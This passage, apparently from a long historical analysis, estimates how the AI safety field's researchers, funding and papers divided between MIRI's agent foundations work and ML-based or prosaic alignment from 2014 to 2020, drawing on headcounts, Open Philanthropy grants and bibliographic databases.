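| Total out of eight | 2 or 3 | 4 to 7 | 7 |

The prosaic share of the listed projects is 25 to 38% under the strict definition, 50 to 88% under the middle one and 88% under the wide one. These percentages don't describe the whole field, because the projects were listed for being well known or hard to classify, and each counts once, whether it was a single paper or a plan that a team worked on for years.

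Iterated amplification and reward modelling are the clearest cases of prosaic alignment, because both start from existing training methods. Critch and Krueger quote Leike and colleagues, who wrote that a solution that does not scale with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap".

The middle definition gives the least certain total because it depends on what researchers expected AGI to be like, and they often had no need to say. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* addresses practical problems in modern machine learning systems and expects such work to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Someone could agree with that whatever they expected AGI to be like. Christiano was one of Amodei's co-authors on the paper, so someone classifying papers by their authors' beliefs might count it as partly prosaic. The results in *AI Safety Gridworlds* are likewise interesting with or without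 a theory of how AGI will arrive.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is hard to place for a different reason. It has a machine learning name and came from machine learning researchers, and a prosaic AGI would probably have to learn goals from people. But the game is a mathematical description of how an ideal robot should behave, and the mathematics would be the same whether the robot contained a neural network or something nobody has invented yet. In 2017 MIRI's website carried Ryan Carey's analysis of whether a robot playing this game would let people correct it, which is the sort of question agent foundations researchers like to ask. The game does not meet the strict definition because it does not provide a way to train an existing kind of system to play the robot's part.

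The mesa-optimisation paper looks much more like theory. It contains no experiments, and it develops the worry behind MIRI's argument from evolution. Yet it is about what gradient descent might produce in training very capable models, so it bears more directly on prosaic AGI than an agent in a gridworld does. It is prosaic in the strict sense if describing an obstacle to alignment counts as working on alignment. Classifying it by employer would be a mistake, since Hubinger went on to work at MIRI and another researcher later gave him as an example of someone there who thought prosaic alignment was possible.

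These shares also depend on how the field is defined. Someone using Christiano's narrow definition of alignment might leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, because both mix alignment with competence. Including adjacent ML research might add, for example, four studies of robustness and interpretability by people with no interest in AI risk.

| Boundary of the field | Projects | Prosaic in the strict sense | Uses machine learning systems or concepts |
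|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow alignment only | 6 | 33 to 50% | 83% |
| The eight projects | 8 | 25 to 38% | 88% |
| Four adjacent studies added | 12 | 17 to 25% | 92% |

Counting more adjacent studies as alignment research raises the share of projects that use machine learning and lowers the share that are strictly prosaic, because adjacent studies use machine learning but do not try to align AGI. With those studies included, someone could describe the same twelve projects by saying that nine in ten used machine learning or that as few as one in six were prosaic alignment.

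## How many researchers worked on what

Nobody took a proper census of the AI risk field between 2014 and 2020. Several people counted its researchers, often to show how few there were, but hardly any recorded what each person worked on. Their counts are still a fair test of the mathematics account, because we can compare them with the number of researchers at MIRI. They are much less informative about prosaic alignment.

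### 2014 to 2016

Seb Farquhar made the earliest useful count, in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He was mainly tracking funding, but that required deciding who was in the field. He included self-described AI safety projects and projects that people in the field had told him about. For organisations that worked on safety only part of the time, he estimated the share from their lists of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and anyone who worked on topics like verification or transparency for reasons unrelated to AI risk, which excludes most adjacent ML research.

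According to Farquhar, FHI and MIRI did almost all of the field's work in 2014. FHI mostly studied strategy and did a little technical research, while MIRI's technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. That left hardly anyone to work on prosaic alignment, so its share of technical research must have been close to zero. This fits the mathematics account but is also compatible with the machine learning account.

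By the end of 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of explicit AI safety programme. MIRI still had the largest research group, with seven research fellows. Farquhar thought DeepMind probably came next, with three to four FTEs, most of whom had joined at the end of the year. He warned that this figure came from anecdotes about hiring and that DeepMind had not confirmed it. He also wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain probably had 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs, but did not say whether he meant each or both together.

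If he meant both together, the three companies had 3.5 to 5.5 safety researchers, and MIRI's 7 made up 56 to 67% of the total across the four organisations. If he meant each of them, the companies had 4 to 7, and MIRI's share was 50 to 64%. On either reading, MIRI had between half and two thirds of the researchers on the named teams.

This calculation leaves out academics. Farquhar described academic research on technical safety as very diverse and mostly funded by grants from the Future of Life Institute, but did not say how many people did it. If academics added ten FTEs in total, an invented figure, MIRI's share would be only 29 to 34%. Whether MIRI employed most of the field's technical researchers at the end of 2016 therefore depends on how many academics there were.

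With teams this small, a few people changing jobs could also greatly change each organization's share of researchers. Farquhar noted that several key researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI. If MIRI had seven researchers and the companies had five, two people moving from MIRI to DeepMind would cut MIRI's share from 58% to 42%, even if both continued the same research.

### 2017 and 2018

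Robert Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours in 2017, estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the risks from advanced AI. His estimate covered the whole problem, including strategy and policy research, so the number of technical researchers would have been smaller. In a 2022 Twitter thread, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated that there were about 30 AI safety researchers in 2017, though he later said he had written the thread off the top of his head. The two estimates are compatible if most of the people in Wiblin's estimate were not doing technical research.

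MIRI did not publish a headcount every year, but its fundraising posts give enough information to estimate one. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the team to 20, so it must have had about 11 at the end of 2017. MIRI also wrote in the post that donors had helped it double the size of its research team over the two years, which fits this estimate.

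The increase from the seven research fellows Farquhar counted a year earlier to 11 research staff may overstate MIRI's growth, because "research staff" is a broader term and by the end of 2017 included software engineers. MIRI (2017) had just announced the first of these engineers, and wrote that high turnover among its researchers had left it with fewer net additions that year than planned. If Todd's figure of 30 is about right, 11 people would have been 37% of the total.

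The most useful count is from September 2018, when Sören Mindermann, a researcher with ties to CHAI and FHI, counted 37 researchers outside MIRI who focused on safety and another 38 who worked on it part time. Daniel Filan, who was at CHAI, estimated that its Berkeley branch had 8 to 11 people, which would make it slightly smaller than MIRI.

That same month, MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired two full-time researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun. Adding them to the 11 from the end of 2017 gives 13. This number is uncertain because MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names three people who joined the research staff that year (Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett). It does not mention Shlegeris, so MIRI may already have counted him in 2017. Payor and Kmett may have joined before or after September. Any total from 12 to 14 seems possible.

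If M is the number of researchers at MIRI, its share of the people who focused on safety was:

MIRI's share = M / (M + 37)

This comes to 24% if M is 12, 26% if M is 13, and 27% if M is 14, so the uncertainty about who joined when changes the result by only about three percentage points.

The part-timers affect MIRI's share more. If each of the 38 spent half their time on safety, they would add 19 FTEs and reduce MIRI's share to 19%. Counting each of them as a whole person would reduce it to 15%. MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018 for an average of about two and a half months each, or roughly two FTEs. Including the interns and leaving out the part-timers would raise MIRI's share to 29%.

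MIRI's share of the field seems to have fallen from at least half to about a quarter in less than two years, even though MIRI was growing. Some of this fall may only reflect who was counted, since the figures for the end of 2016 leave out academics and Mindermann's total probably includes some. If it includes Filan's 8 to 11 people at CHAI, removing them would raise MIRI's share to 31 to 33%, still well short of half.

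These numbers are evidence against the version of the mathematics account in which agent foundations dominated the field until language models arrived. OpenAI unveiled GPT-2 in February 2019, five months after Mindermann's count. By then, there were almost three researchers outside MIRI for every one inside it, not counting people who worked on safety part time.

### 2020

By February 2020, MIRI expected to have a research team of 20, including one person on a six-month trial. A 2020 Vox article put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 50 worldwide. If both figures were right, MIRI's share would have been 40%, well above its share in 2018.

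This is hard to believe. Mindermann's 37 researchers and MIRI's 13 already added up to 50 in September 2018, and MIRI had hired about seven more people since then. For the total to still be 50, the rest of the field would have had to shrink from 37 to 30 while safety research was attracting more money and interest. The article's figure was more likely a round number that was already out of date.

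Gavin Leech collected several longer lists in 2020, when he was trying to compare the explicit AI safety field with academia.

- 94 people had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018. Leech knew of 37 who worked on safety full time.
- About 110 researchers had published something in 2019 that appeared in an annual review of AI safety research by a writer called Larks.
- 80,000 Hours' Google group on AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them early in their careers.
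- Issa Rice, in *AI Watch*, a public database of people and organisations, had 778 names. Leech thought that many of them worked on other risks or were no longer active.

The count of 37 full-time forum writers covers a different group from Mindermann's total, so it doesn't confirm that total. Mindermann left out MIRI, whose researchers contributed to the forum. The forum count omits anyone who published only in journals or at conferences, as many machine learning researchers do.

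Larks's list is probably the best of the four for estimating MIRI's share, because it lists people who had recently done some research. MIRI was keeping most of its work private, so some of its 20 researchers may not have been on the list. If they all were, MIRI's share was 20 out of 110, or 18%. If none of them were, it was 20 out of 130, or 15%. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who helped with a single safety paper in 2019 counts as much as someone who worked only on safety all year.

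Leech also estimated the number of people at each organisation, and someone who was working on AI governance later objected that many of his numbers were much too high. Leech put MIRI at 40, but its page of research staff listed 9. He put CHAI at 41, but its entire staff was 24, including visiting fellows and assistants. He put FHI at 34, but the objector could find only 4 people in its AI safety research group. The whole institute had 59 staff, many of them philosophers or specialists in biosecurity.

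Another participant pointed out that Leech had included people who worked on strategy and policy. Leech replied that the numbers were old. He had counted doctoral students at CHAI, and at FHI he had included a programme for research scholars because he expected it to grow, which it did not. People with connections to MIRI had told him that it had many more staff than the page showed. He added that Evan Hubinger, who worked there, "didn't blink" when someone suggested a figure between 20 and 50.

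Going by MIRI's own figure of 20 for early 2020, Leech's estimate of 40 was about twice too high and the objector's figure of 9 was too low. The objector was looking at the page later, and Leech thought both MIRI and FHI had suffered somewhat in the meantime.

Errors like these affect MIRI's share less than the total, because Leech overestimated the other organisations too. MIRI had 35% of the people at MIRI, CHAI and FHI by his figures, and 24% by the objector's.

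*AI Watch* is even harder to use for this purpose, because most of its entries are incomplete. By June 2024, it contained 9,061 positions, of which Rice had labelled 49 as technical research and left 8,928 without a subject. More than 6,000 positions had no end date, so we can't tell from the database who was still in a job in, say, 2018. It lists 363 people under OpenAI, far more than ever worked on safety there before GPT-3. It also lists Christiano under ten organisations, so adding up the organisations' totals would count him ten times.

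80,000 Hours nevertheless drew on this database for a later estimate of about 300 people in 2022, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 100 and 1,500. The range was this wide even though the estimate covered only people working directly on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* explained that the count left out people still training for such work and people who supported the field from outside, such as the article's own author.

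### Why researchers outside MIRI were not all doing prosaic alignment

Some researchers at MIRI didn't work on agent foundations, and some researchers elsewhere didn't work on prosaic alignment. Without these exceptions, the headcounts would give a prosaic share of about 75% for September 2018.

Some people outside MIRI did the kind of theory MIRI was known for. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind were both MIRI research associates, a title for people who collaborated with MIRI without being on its staff. Under Mindermann's definition, both would count as outside MIRI. In 2019, Kumar and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant argued that the field should prioritize approaches that work well without models of humans, which would rule out much of reward learning. The academic theorists at Duke and Cornell whom Critch had pointed to also did MIRI's kind of theory.

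Many others outside MIRI did ML-based safety research that was not prosaic in the strict sense, such as DeepMind's gridworlds work. One person could also do both kinds of research. Leike, for example, was the first author of the gridworlds paper and, a year later, of the reward modelling agenda, and a headcount would not show how much time he spent on each.

MIRI's staff also became more varied. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire around ten more researchers over the next two years, mostly software engineers, to work on new projects alongside agent foundations. Some of these projects aimed to find entirely new foundations for optimisation, which is neither traditional agent foundations nor prosaic alignment. When Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, he planned to work on a prosaic alignment problem in Christiano's iterated amplification, which was how to make sure that the trained models have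 the goals their trainers intended.

Still, the headcounts provide an upper limit. If everyone outside MIRI and nobody inside it was doing prosaic alignment, the prosaic share in September 2018 was 73 to 76%. One or two exceptions at MIRI, like Hubinger, would raise this by only a few percentage points.

A lower limit is harder to find, because it requires a list of people who were definitely doing prosaic alignment. The nearest thing to one is a table in *AI Watch* that matches research agendas with people. Rice lists Christiano, Shlegeris and Dario Amodei under iterated amplification, and Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg under recursive reward modelling. These agendas are the two clearest examples of prosaic alignment among the projects discussed earlier, and they account for nine people, or 18% of 50.

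That figure could be slightly too high or much too low. Some of the nine had other jobs, including Legg, who was also helping to run a company. But the table omits Geoffrey Irving from the entry for debate, which he proposed, and it doesn't list every engineer or student who worked on these agendas.

We can also guess the prosaic share by counting projects instead of people. Five of the eight well-known projects discussed earlier came from outside MIRI, and two of those five, iterated amplification and the reward modelling agenda, were prosaic in the strict sense. If researchers outside MIRI were divided in the same proportion, 40% of them were doing prosaic alignment. They made up about 74% of the field in September 2018, so the prosaic share of the whole field would be about 30%. Five projects are a tiny, non-random sample, but 30% is probably closer to the truth than either 18% or 76%.

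### Why later estimates cannot be read backwards

Stephen McAleese has published two estimates of the field's growth, one in 2022 and one in 2025. Neither is based on counts from the years before GPT-3, though they cover every year and appear to show how many people worked on each topic.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese listed 70 organisations that did technical AI safety research, with a founding year, a category and an estimated number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each. To estimate FTEs, he looked at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent research, and then made what he called an intuitive guess. To estimate the size of the field in earlier years, he assumed that each organisation had had the same number of researchers since it was founded.

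The effect is easy to see by comparing his figures with those from the time.

| Organisation and date | Figure from the time | McAleese's 2025 figure applied to that date |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, end of 2016 | 7 research fellows | 10 |
| DeepMind, end of 2016 | 3 to 4 | 30 |
| OpenAI, end of 2016 | At most 1.5 | 15 |
| CHAI, September 2018 | 8 to 11 at Berkeley | 10 |
| MIRI, February 2020 | 20 | 10 |

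The figure for CHAI is about right, but the errors in the others make agent foundations look less important than it was. DeepMind and OpenAI grew a great deal after 2016, so using their later size exaggerates how many safety researchers they had early on. MIRI grew until 2020 and then shrank, so using its later size understates its 2020 team by half. Applied to the end of 2016, McAleese's figures would give MIRI 18% of the researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, while Farquhar's give it more than half.

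The categories cause a similar problem. McAleese put OpenAI under language model safety, which is a reasonable description of its work in 2025. But he also gave it a starting date of 2016, so anyone who uses the table to count researchers in that year will find 15 people at OpenAI working on language model safety, three years before GPT-2. Truthful AI, a small group that he also dated to 2016, brings the total to 18, while agent foundations has only the ten people at MIRI. Counting this way absurdly makes language model safety nearly twice as big as agent foundations in 2016.

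The table also misplaces or omits some groups. It lists a group of 15 under Krueger at Cambridge from 2016 onwards, although he was still at Mila in 2020. It omits Ought, whose work was close to Christiano's, and so leaves out some of the prosaic alignment work being done at the time.

Someone who had been around the field in 2015 told McAleese that his estimate of about 50 researchers for that year seemed too high, and guessed that there had been at most 30. McAleese agreed. He explained that his model assumed each organisation had a constant number of researchers from its founding, and that DeepMind's 30, for example, was probably too high for the early years.

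McAleese's 2022 estimate used a more realistic method, in which each organisation grew in a straight line from almost nothing to its size in 2022. Another commenter noted that the older estimate had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the newer one had more than 100. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations as well as changing the model. But a straight line is also wrong for an organisation like MIRI, which had more researchers in 2020 than in 2022. The 2022 estimate did not divide technical researchers by topic, so it cannot show what share worked on prosaic alignment.

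### The prosaic share by year

The table gives the range for each date with a usable count. The MIRI and prosaic shares are both out of technical researchers, and "prosaic" is used in its strict sense.

| Date | Researchers counted | MIRI's share | Prosaic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No headcount, but almost all at FHI and MIRI | Most of the technical work | Close to 0% |
| End of 2016 | 10.5 to 14 on the named teams, without academics | 50 to 67% | 0 to 50% |
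| 2017 | About 30 | 37% | 3 to 63% |
| September 2018 | 49 to 51, without part-timers | 24 to 27% | 18 to 76%, perhaps about 30% |
| 2020 | 50 to 130 | 15 to 40% | 7 to 85% |

The upper limit for each year from 2016 onwards assumes that everyone outside MIRI was doing prosaic alignment. The lower limits are rougher. For the end of 2016 it is zero, because Christiano had only just made his case for prosaic alignment and may not have been on any of the teams that Farquhar counted. For 2017 it includes only Christiano, one person out of 30. For 2020 it is the same nine people as in 2018, out of the largest plausible total of 130, so it leaves out anyone who joined them in between.

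The range for 2020 is wider than the range for 2018 because the 2020 counts are less reliable, so the wider range isn't evidence that prosaic alignment's share changed. The figures for 2016 and 2018 are easier to compare. At the end of 2016, at most half of the researchers on the named teams worked on prosaic alignment, and probably far fewer did. Less than two years later, a majority of the field may have worked on it, though 30% is a better guess.

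## Where the money went

By Farquhar's estimates in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI spent more than half of the AI risk field's money in 2014 and about a quarter in 2016. He estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he expected it to spend $10.5 million in 2017.

The field had only two budgets in 2014. FHI spent $0.8 million, mostly on strategy, and MIRI spent $0.95 million, which was nearly all the money for technical research. By 2016 MIRI's budget had grown to $1.75 million, but the rest of the field had grown faster, so MIRI's share of the total fell from 54% to 27%.

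### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar tried to count money in the year people did the work, not the year a funder announced the grant. He left out adjacent ML research because he found it hard to judge its relevance and to get budgets for it. Including it would have made the total mostly a measure of what universities and companies spent on reliable software. But an academic who had studied anomaly detection for years would still have been counted once a safety funder paid for some of the work.

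Farquhar's figures for companies are the weakest. He asked researchers how much time individuals at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain spent on safety, then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He warned that someone who left a poorly funded post at a non-profit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his model, even if their research stayed the same. Several key researchers had made such moves, so part of the growth in company spending came from higher pay.

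This matters less when comparing whole organisations. MIRI's $1.75 million budget comes to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, but it also had to cover support staff and MIRI's other work.

### The Future of Life Institute's grants

Much of the new academic money came from Elon Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million after the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute announced grants to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants. It later put the round's total at $6.5 million.

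The table sorts the money by type of work. The first two amounts are the institute's own figures. The others are approximate, scaled up from the share of each grant that Farquhar assigned to 2016.

| Type of work | Amount |
|---|---|
| A strategy research centre under Nick Bostrom | $1.5 million |
| Conferences and education | $0.45 million |
| Machine learning safety and learning what people value | $1.4 million |
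| Agent foundations | $0.3 million |
| Other technical work, such as software verification and machine ethics | $1.7 million |
| Other projects on strategy, ethics, law and economics | $1.1 million |

ML-based projects therefore got about five times as much money as agent foundations. But the programme was meant to bring in mainstream academics, and MIRI already had its own donors, so this ratio is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

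Deep learning was also somewhat under-represented among the round's winners, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains that Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. Finalists were advised, based on first-round reviewers' comments, that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the effort.

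The project closest to prosaic alignment was Christiano's, which received about $50,000, less than 1% of the total. He wanted to design systems that do what a human operator would have done if someone had asked. Another grant recipient, the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, complained in its project summary in Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* that the prevailing way to study whether self-modifying machines would stay benevolent was to write mathematical proofs that rest on unrealistic assumptions. So at least one group of machine learning researchers saw the field in 2015 much as the mathematics account describes it.

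### Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, MIRI's largest grant up to then. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it after an unusually thorough review.

MIRI submitted five recent results, all on agent foundations. Four, including logical induction, were about giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about systems that reason about themselves. Eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, read the papers on every result except logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) also read them. One programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

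Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might fund. It compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. There was a strong consensus among the advisers that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

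That is close to the case Christiano had in mind when he argued for prosaic alignment, although he was the adviser most optimistic about MIRI. All four advisers co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Open Philanthropy got its technical advice from machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy also wrote that safety research was probably most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning, and worried that almost nobody at MIRI had hands-on experience with it.

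Open Philanthropy said it funded MIRI anyway because MIRI had worked on the problem when few others did, might be right, and was less likely than other groups to get money from traditional sources. It also hoped, though not confidently, that MIRI's new machine learning agenda might turn out better. A funder with these motives may give more to a neglected approach than its opinion of the research would suggest.

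### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) accepted that most of the reviews were negative and called the criticisms generally reasonable. It defended two of the papers as steps towards logical induction, which it considered much more significant. MIRI wrote that if the reviewers had missed this, it might have explained the work poorly, or the importance of the results might have been hard to see from the papers alone.

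Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviewers point by point. One reviewer doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems, and Soares did not expect them to either. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims about what a program will do, and he hoped the results would help explain reasoning in general.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) traced most of the dispute to two disagreements. He thought that aligning AI smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder than Open Philanthropy expected, and that basic research was more likely to change which kind of powerful AI people build first. He did not think the two sides disagreed about how likely people were, by default, to understand the reasoning of the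 first such systems. MIRI's work on agent foundations therefore didn't depend on deep learning failing. MIRI could expect opaque systems to come first and still do this work because it thought aligning them would be so difficult.

### The larger grant of 2017

In 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's technical safety work thought there was about a 10% chance that this part of MIRI's research, if it matured, would significantly help developers build aligned AI. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason from human examples and feedback, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

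Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support for MIRI that October, to $3.75 million over three years. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but that the case for a small chance of very high value now looked much stronger. It had also made more grants to other groups, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

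The official who gave the 10% estimate also noted that MIRI could grow if it had more money, while most other technical safety work needed a lot of his staff's time as well as money. Open Philanthropy could therefore prefer ML-based research and still find it easier to fund MIRI.

### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2015 to 2020

| Recipient and year | Amount | Average per year | Type of support |
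|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.19 million | Varied by project | Part of the mixed grant round |
| MIRI, 2016 | $0.5 million for one year | $0.5 million | Agent foundations and MIRI's machine learning agenda |
| CHAI, 2016 | $5.56 million over five years | $1.11 million | Launch of an academic safety centre |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | $10 million | General support for an AI laboratory |
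| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | General support for a safety organisation |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | Same |
| MIRI, 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | $3.85 million | Same |

MIRI received $14.6 million in these grants, more than two and a half times as much as CHAI. More than half of MIRI's money came in 2020, however, and much of it would pay for work after GPT-3. The table understates support for ML-based safety research because it leaves out Open Philanthropy's funding for machine learning researchers at universities and its fellowships for doctoral students. It also leaves out two small Open Philanthropy grants that went through MIRI but did not pay for agent foundations: $100,000 for strategy research at AI Impacts and $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety.

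The OpenAI grant was much larger than the others, but it supported the whole laboratory, and the safety team was only a small part of that. If each recipient spent its grants evenly over time, then in 2018 MIRI had $1.25 million of Open Philanthropy's money, CHAI had $1.11 million and OpenAI had $10 million. ML-based research then got 47% of the safety money at these three organisations if none of the OpenAI grant went to safety, and 90% if all of it did. It would have received more than MIRI if OpenAI had spent just 2% of its grant on safety.

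### When machine learning overtook agent foundations

Farquhar's estimates are the best guide to the date because they include the companies' own spending. The table groups his figures by type of technical work, in millions of dollars. It counts all of MIRI's research budget as agent foundations, and its ML-based total includes eight academic projects that the Future of Life Institute funded.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
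|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 2.09 |
| ML-based: companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| ML-based: CHAI | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| ML-based: other academics | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ML-based: total | 0 | 0.70 | 2.18 | 3.05 |

On these figures, spending on ML-based safety research overtook spending on agent foundations in 2016, but only by $0.33 million, and at least two of the entries look too high. Farquhar put DeepMind's spending at $1 million, enough to employ just over three researchers for the whole year, but most of them arrived at the end. If DeepMind spent $0.4 million, as it had in 2015, agent foundations was still ahead. Farquhar's figure for OpenAI also seems to count Christiano as a full-time employee, although MIRI listed him at Berkeley that September. With both corrections, the ML-based total falls to about $1.28 million.

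MIRI's budget creates an error in the other direction, because MIRI announced in May 2016 that it would spend a significant fraction of its research time on its machine learning agenda. If the agenda took just a fifth of MIRI's 2016 budget, ML-based research would be slightly ahead again, even with the corrections for DeepMind and OpenAI.

In 2015 agent foundations had more than twice as much money as ML-based research, but ML-based research had probably overtaken it by 2017. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 puts ML-based research ahead by almost $1 million. He called the forecast a very loose guess, but halving his cost for each company researcher would still leave the two about level, without counting any of Open Philanthropy's new money for OpenAI or MIRI's own machine learning work. The change most likely happened in 2017, though 2016 is a real possibility.

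Prosaic alignment in the strict sense got far less money than ML-based research as a whole. It received about $0.47 million in 2016 if all of OpenAI's safety spending and that year's part of Christiano's grant went to it. That would be 7% of the field's money, or 10% of the money for technical work, though some of DeepMind's research may also count as prosaic alignment.

MIRI kept growing after it lost its lead. In April 2020, weeks before GPT-3 appeared, MIRI (2020) announced a $7.7 million grant. Together with money still due from 2019, the grant would provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, four times what MIRI spent in 2016. A later estimate put the field's total spending at around $50 million in 2020, which would make MIRI's share about 15%.

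Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee's combined judgements had determined the amount, so the size of the grant does not mean that it had come to favour agent foundations. By then MIRI was keeping most of its research private and employing engineers on other projects, so its budget is only an upper limit on what it spent on agent foundations.

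## What the papers and citations show

CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI published more technical AI safety research between 2016 and 2020 than any other organisations, including MIRI. This is further evidence against the claim that agent foundations dominated the field until language models arrived. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because MIRI kept most of its research private from November 2018 and some of the research at the other four was as mathematical as MIRI's.

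### How many papers there were

The four names come from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020, partly to help donors compare organisations. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) The core of the database is about 360 journal articles, conference papers, books and other formal writing from 17 organisations that work at least partly on AI safety. Riedel and Deibel tried to find everything of this kind from 2016 onwards. They searched less thoroughly for other items, such as older papers, blog posts and research from elsewhere, and collected about 570 of them.

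Riedel and Deibel included an item only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it and it contributed something substantial to making such AI safe. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, but they left it out if someone would probably have written it without that concern. The database therefore excludes most adjacent ML research.

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
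|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all sources | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers plus blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in papers. Most of it was in conference papers, but conference papers on subjects like forecasting and governance increased, which is evidence against the pandemic as the cause. Recent papers were also harder to find, which may account for some of the fall. The four largest contributors all published less, so one approach probably wasn't replacing another.

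Papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32, or from 21% to 39% of the total. Judging the field in 2020 by its best-known organisations would therefore have meant missing more than a third of its technical papers. The true share may be higher, because Riedel and Deibel had no systematic way to find research from outside those organisations.

Larks has reviewed the field's research every year since 2016 to help donors compare each organisation's output with its budget. On Leech's reading, the review for 2019 covered about 110 researchers and 50 paper-sized results. Riedel and Deibel found 92 papers for the same year, so estimates of the field's output depend heavily on what people count.

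Machine learning papers on safety had reached the big conferences before GPT-3. The Future of Life Institute published a report on the 2016 NIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, and its author was happy to find a lot of safety-related research there. A symposium and a workshop dealt with near-term problems, and another workshop also covered long-term ones. The report's list of papers relevant to long-term safety begins with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. The first paper listed, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is about a robot that has to learn a person's goal.

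### Which machine learning papers belonged to the field

It is often hard to tell whether concern about transformative AI motivated a paper, and a few decisions about which papers to count can change which ones appear most important. Dan Hendrycks, for example, was the first author of two 2019 papers on making image recognition more reliable. The database included only the one with co-authors at DeepMind, even though the other had four times as many citations and would have been the most cited technical paper of its year by a wide margin.

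A machine learning researcher pointed this out after the database appeared, but admitted to some bias because of having co-written related work. Riedel added the missing paper but expected to remove it at the next review, because people would probably have done the research even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The researcher replied that the same was true of most of the papers from CHAI and DeepMind. About half of DeepMind's papers were on almost the same topics as outside research that Riedel was thinking of removing, and some were direct follow-ups to it. Riedel agreed that most of those should be removed too.

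The critic also imagined a small group at MIRI working on verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave as specified, and thought its papers would probably have qualified for the database if other academics had ignored them. Yet the database at first left out a paper by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, one of two that the critic credited with making verification a busy research topic, though it included related work by the critic and two colleagues. Riedel agreed that MIRI's papers might have qualified, because its researchers would have explained the connection to transformative AI, which makes a paper's purpose much easier for a non-expert to see. Riedel would have resolved such an inconsistency by leaving out MIRI's papers too.

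The database may therefore favour agent foundations, because its rules generally admit papers on the foundations of decision theory for AGI but exclude a typical paper on fooling image classifiers. But it may favour machine learning in another way, because a machine learning paper was more likely to be included if one of its authors worked at an organisation with a safety team.

Removing the doubtful papers would raise the share of agent foundations, though probably not by much. Suppose CHAI and DeepMind wrote 36 of the 73 papers from 2019, and 8 of the others were on agent foundations. (The 36 and the 8 are invented.) Removing 20 of the 36 would raise the share from 11% to 15%.

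### MIRI's unpublished research

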